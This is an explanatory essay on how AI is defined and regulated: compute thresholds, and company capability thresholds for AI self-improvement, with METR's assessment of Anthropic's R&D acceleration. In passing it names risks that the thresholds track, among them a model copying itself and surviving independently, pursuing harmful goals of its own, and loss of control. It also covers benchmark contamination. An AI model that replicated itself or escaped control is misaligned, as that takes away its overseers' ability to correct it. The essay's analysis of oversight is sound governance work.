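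So an agent might port half a million lines of code and still run on a model that is not a "frontier model" under California law. The threshold has stayed fixed while the ability that a given amount of computing can produce has grown. Suppose, for illustration, that reaching a given level of ability takes a third as much computing each year as it did the year before. A model that takes 10^26 operations this year would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. By the third year, at 3.7 × 10^24, an equally capable model would also be below the EU's threshold. A compute threshold therefore has the opposite fault from the AI effect, because it leaves out new machines that are as capable as those it was meant to cover.

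IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own can miss capable models, and that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has proposed 10^25. McCandlish thought the lower figure might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

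That makes the proposal more credible, since Anthropic is asking for a rule that would cover more of its own models. The claim also makes the company's engineering look good, and outsiders cannot compare the figures because the large laboratories usually keep theirs secret. Lowering the threshold tenfold would only delay the problem, by about two years at the illustrative rate above. McCandlish wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

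### Technique, use or size

The case for defining AI by technique is that engineers can check whether a program contains a neural network, for example, without anyone having to decide whether it thinks. But technique is a poor guide to harm. An antibiotic recommendation can kill a patient whether it comes from a neural network, MYCIN's rules or a spreadsheet. A legal list of techniques also gives companies a reason to describe their products differently, and sellers of expert systems renamed theirs "business rules" even without a law to encourage them. If legislators update the list, it is no longer fixed in any useful sense, and companies have to check which version applies.

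Defining by use would address the antibiotic prescription directly. A law could require anyone who automates prescribing, hiring or lending to meet certain standards, however the software works. Much of the EU Act regulates particular uses, but only for software that meets the definition in Article 3(1), so it matters whether logistic regression meets it. If the use creates the risk, it is not clear what the definition adds, other than reducing paperwork for the owners of ordinary software.

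Regulation by use works less well for a general-purpose model, because its developer cannot list the uses in advance. The same coding agent can translate Bun or look for weaknesses in a hospital's network. Some of the risks that worry legislators could also arise inside the company that trains a model, before any customer uses it. The EU Act therefore has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which is where the count of operations applies.

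California's SB 53 also considers the developer's size, reserving its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Auditors already check revenue, and the threshold spares university groups and small start-ups a compliance department they could not afford. But revenue doesn't measure what a company has built, and a new laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it earns anything. Training that needs fewer operations also costs less, so the progress that brings a model under a compute threshold may also let companies below the revenue threshold build it.

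## Capability thresholds for AI that writes code and does AI research

The large AI companies have their own safety policies, based on what models can do rather than how many operations their training took. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises extra safeguards or other action. One ability they cover is AI research, because a model that speeds up research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner. The companies have found it difficult to word the thresholds so that they keep working as both the models and the researchers change.

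### Four versions of one threshold

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI can make a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

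The framework's first version, from December 2023, included self-improvement in a broader category that also covered a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. OpenAI later narrowed its categories to risks that met several criteria, including that it considered them plausible, severe and measurable. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

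Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, gives two ways to cross its threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, meaning that Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the baseline rate and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

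Google DeepMind also has one level for acceleration and one for automation. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, a model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it could do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. The original framework, from May 2024, gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of acceleration. The later wording is less likely to set the, threshold in the wrong place, but it is harder to test. The version now in force, from April 2026, combines the company's treatment of AI research with its treatment of misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful goals of its own. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this version still relies on the company's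 internal judgement.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets no capability threshold for AI research. Developers who sign it define their own risk tiers based on what a model can do, under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office. An early draft listed automated AI research as a separate risk. The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control, and mentions automated research only as one of the capabilities that may contribute to them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the code, has tiers for those four risks.

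| Threshold | Baseline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High and Critical | How OpenAI's researchers worked, and how fast its models improved, in 2024 | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Anthropic | The rate it would expect, and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI | Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | "Historical rates", and the cost of a human team | Google DeepMind |
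| EU code | None for AI research | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision |

Only OpenAI gives a date for its baseline, the level of performance against which it measures a change. Its Critical level also requires progress to become five times as fast, while Anthropic's threshold requires it to become twice as fast. A laboratory could therefore announce "dramatic acceleration" under Anthropic's policy while remaining well short of Critical under OpenAI's.

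Under all three company policies, the company that wants to release a model also decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement, and criticises OpenAI for never defining a superhuman research scientist. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations embed evaluators in the company, which may address the criticism about testing but not the one about definitions.

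### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic has revised its threshold repeatedly and published its reasons. The 2023 policy had a threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently, but none for AI research. Anthropic added one in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher by dramatically speeding up progress.

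As models improved, it became harder to show that they had not reached the lower level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that confidently ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions had committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new policy dropped that unconditional promise, on the grounds that if a careful company stopped alone, careless ones might take the lead. The current version has no entry-level threshold, although it says that adding earlier or more measurable thresholds "may be sensible".

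The February text described acceleration as making two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. Readers could take this to mean doubling either the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant the progress of AI. In a footnote's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and makes algorithms three times as efficient, so models gain a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means gaining a factor of 81 in one year, which doubling the number of researchers would probably not achieve.

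Anthropic changed the wording again in July, after staff raised a case in which AI makes research much faster but a chip shortage slows it by the same amount, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this should not count as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue as before. It wrote that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

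These reasons make sense, but the revisions also removed the dates. Anyone can look up what happened between 2018 and 2024. To find the fastest sustained rate "in the absence of significant AI contributions", Anthropic now has to decide when those contributions became significant. If it chooses 2026, any speed-up during 2025 becomes part of the baseline, and progress has to be even faster to count as double.

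### The share of code that AI writes

A company could avoid these difficulties by measuring how much of its code AI writes. Anthropic reported that AI wrote about 80 per cent of the code it added to its own software in May 2026. But Fortran would have passed a 50 per cent threshold in 1958, when Backus reported that its translator was producing more than half of the instructions at the installations using it.

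The machine's share of programming depends on the unit counted. Fortran's translator produced about seven machine instructions per statement. If an installation's programmers wrote 1,000 Fortran statements and another 7,000 machine instructions by hand, the finished programs would contain about 14,000 instructions, half of them produced by the translator. But people would have typed all 8,000 lines of the source code, an eighth of them in Fortran, so the machine's share of typed lines would be zero.

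The same problem affects the current figure. If Claude writes 80 lines of a program and a person writes 20, a compiler still produces every machine instruction, so neither of them has written anything when measured in machine instructions. Even counting lines can mislead if one author is wordier. If Claude needed seven lines for something a person would write in one, its 80 lines would be equivalent to about 11 of the person's, and its share of the work would be 36 per cent.

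Nevertheless, unlike the 1958 figure, the 2026 figure of 80 per cent shows that people at one company, Anthropic, have handed over most of the writing of source code. Claude writes in programming languages that people also use, so the count covers work that Anthropic's engineers would previously have typed themselves. It also covers choices of method, which Fortran's programmers had to make for themselves. The figure doesn't show that the engineers needed all of that code, or that the company's models improved any faster because of it.

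Code volume is another possible measure. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase per engineer, but its essay gives two baselines. The introduction compares current output with 2021 to 2025, and a later passage compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. The choice matters because output was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to rise. If output in 2025 averaged twice the earlier level, for example, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level.

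Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluator METR, calculated that the figure would still mean researchers were getting more than twice as much done, if the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Kwa also says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

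### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, tried to measure progress more directly. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

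The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than their rivals. METR judged overall that the pace had doubled, but would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

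METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, although *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The finding applies only to tasks specified well enough for software or another model to grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's understanding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training.

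Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers, which is a plausible reason for secrecy, particularly if the evidence explains how Anthropic became faster. METR kept the right to disclose that it had relied on hidden evidence, so readers at least know what they are taking on trust.

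Access still affected the estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the company had exceeded 2. METR used the private figures to calculate that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Because the threshold was a sharp line at 2, Anthropic could say "not yet" even though its estimate rounded to 2.

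*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling progress would require a much larger change in how researchers work. In Anthropic's own example, if computing still grows threefold in a year, algorithms have to improve 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times to reach an 81-fold total, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If their output depends on the square root of labour multiplied by experimental computing, tripling it with the same computers takes nine times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, starts from a two- to threefold increase in output, calculates that it would take four to nine times the labour, and then raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find.

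Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve. The apparent agreement with the square-root estimate is weak evidence, because the square root is a convenient assumption and staff are poor judges of their own productivity. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and misleading framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

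Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not crossed it. The next day, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that the company had crossed it, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" allows this, though someone who had read only the table of thresholds might reasonably have assumed that the thresholds applied to models.

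### Code, releases and users

Two studies of ordinary software development show how much the result depends on where researchers measure it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose managers had ordered them to double their output with AI. The developers submitted twice as many pull requests (proposed changes to a program), and the share of changes that colleagues later reversed did not rise.

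The share of changes that were reversed stayed steady, which is reassuring because careless work would probably have raised it. Even so, the number of reversed changes roughly doubled, along with the total. Managers had also announced what they wanted, so developers could have complied partly by splitting their work into smaller changes.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). At 180 per cent, developers did more than twice as much coding per release. Downloads did not keep pace with coding activity either. Each release may have contained more, or people may have slowed releases by taking as long as ever to review changes and decide what to build. Coding activity would therefore have shown a much larger change than what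 reached users, if either had been used as the basis for a threshold.

### A test that wore out

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems because every model attempts the same tasks, but they soon become too easy. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, has 500 problems that users reported in open-source programs. A model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about a third of the problems at the time, and by late 2025 the best models solved about 80 per cent.

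According to Epoch AI's page on *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the hidden tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A model that remembered the original programmer's fix might pass a test that would wrongly reject a correct solution it worked out itself, so the last few points on the benchmark could reflect memory more than skill.

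OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified even though its own models did well on it, and it identified particular faults in the test that others could look for. No one had to deny that the models had become better at programming. These facts make it harder to dismiss the decision as moving the goalposts.

Newer tests have trouble keeping up too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities used in AI research are also getting harder to measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. He compared the length of task that benchmark scores imply a model can finish 80 per cent of the time with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.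 The benchmark and company figures could both be right, since real tasks are messier and the companies may define success differently. But the gap makes an index built from benchmarks, including the one METR used, a doubtful guide to how fast models are improving at messy work.

### Rules for drafting a threshold

These cases suggest some rules for anyone writing a threshold, though each has a cost.

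A threshold should specify the task and the conditions. Evaluators could argue indefinitely over whether a model is a superhuman research scientist. They would have less to argue about if the threshold were, for example, that a model with $10,000 of computing and no human help can halve the running time of at least ten out of twenty training programs written in 2024. The conditions matter because the same model can score very differently with another set-up, as Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. Because developers train on any task they know about, a regulator could publish the kind of task and the method of choosing examples, but keep the examples secret and replace them often. Developers would still train for that kind of task, and a model might then be good at little else. It would at least have the specified ability, whereas a model that had memorised the answers might not. Dangerous research might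 also take a form that nobody thought to list, so evaluators need the power to act on other evidence, provided they publish it.

The baseline needs a date, and people who report a result should include that date. METR compared Anthropic's progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Chan and Huamani describe the baseline as a year earlier, and Cotra describes it as the previous twelve months. If progress was already speeding up in 2025, these are different claims.

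A baseline tied to a specific year becomes outdated. By 2030, few people will remember how researchers worked in 2024, and every serious model may exceed what those researchers could do. The capability threshold would then cover too many models, whereas an outdated compute threshold covers too few. Covering too many wastes some effort on harmless systems, but the mistake is easy to notice because companies will complain. An undated baseline's failure can be harder to notice, because each improvement becomes part of what counts as normal.

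Capability thresholds work better when based on results than on how closely a model resembles a person. A laboratory's rate of progress could double even if its models could not fully replace a single employee, provided they were very good at most of each job. A model could also resemble an excellent colleague but have little effect on the laboratory's output. Comparisons with people are still useful when they compare results, as in the blind test of MYCIN's prescriptions against those of specialists.

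This rule has a more serious drawback than the others. By the time a laboratory can show that its progress has doubled, it has been moving at the new speed for months. Measured progress also depends on how many computers and researchers the laboratory has, so the same model might trigger the threshold at one company but not at another. OpenAI's Critical level deals with the delay by pairing a measured speed-up with an earlier sign, the superhuman research scientist. Earlier signs seem worth having even if they are vague, provided that the response to them is closer measurement. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR also asked for more evidence of this early kind.

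A developer that changes its threshold should publish the reason and the old wording. Anthropic does both, so its critics can examine the revision that took effect on 8 July 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Changing a threshold so close to when it may have been crossed invites suspicion.

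Revision can be a way of learning, however, and an organisation that could never correct a badly worded threshold would be worse off. One test is whether the reason for a revision would still have been good if no model had been close to the threshold. Anthropic's chip-shortage case passes, since the old wording would have been just as unclear about it in 2023. Anthropic's removal of the entry-level threshold is harder to defend in this way, because the company had just said that it could barely rule out having reached it. Anthropic's later conduct counts in its favour, since it declared in November that it had met the revised threshold even though the wording allowed it to wait.

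Finally, the old measure should keep running alongside the new one for a while. Meteorologists do this when they replace a thermometer, so that they don't mistake a change of instrument for a change in the weather. If Anthropic had kept reporting against its entry-level threshold, outsiders would know whether a model had crossed it since February 2026 and how that related to the doubling of progress. Running both measures costs money, and some old ones should be retired. Continuing to publish SWE-bench Verified scores without acknowledging the faulty tests would mislead people. But the audit that found those tests could also produce a smaller set of sound ones, and evaluators could run two or three generations of models on the old and new measures. If the results differed on which models had improved, the developer would have to explain why before dropping the old measure.
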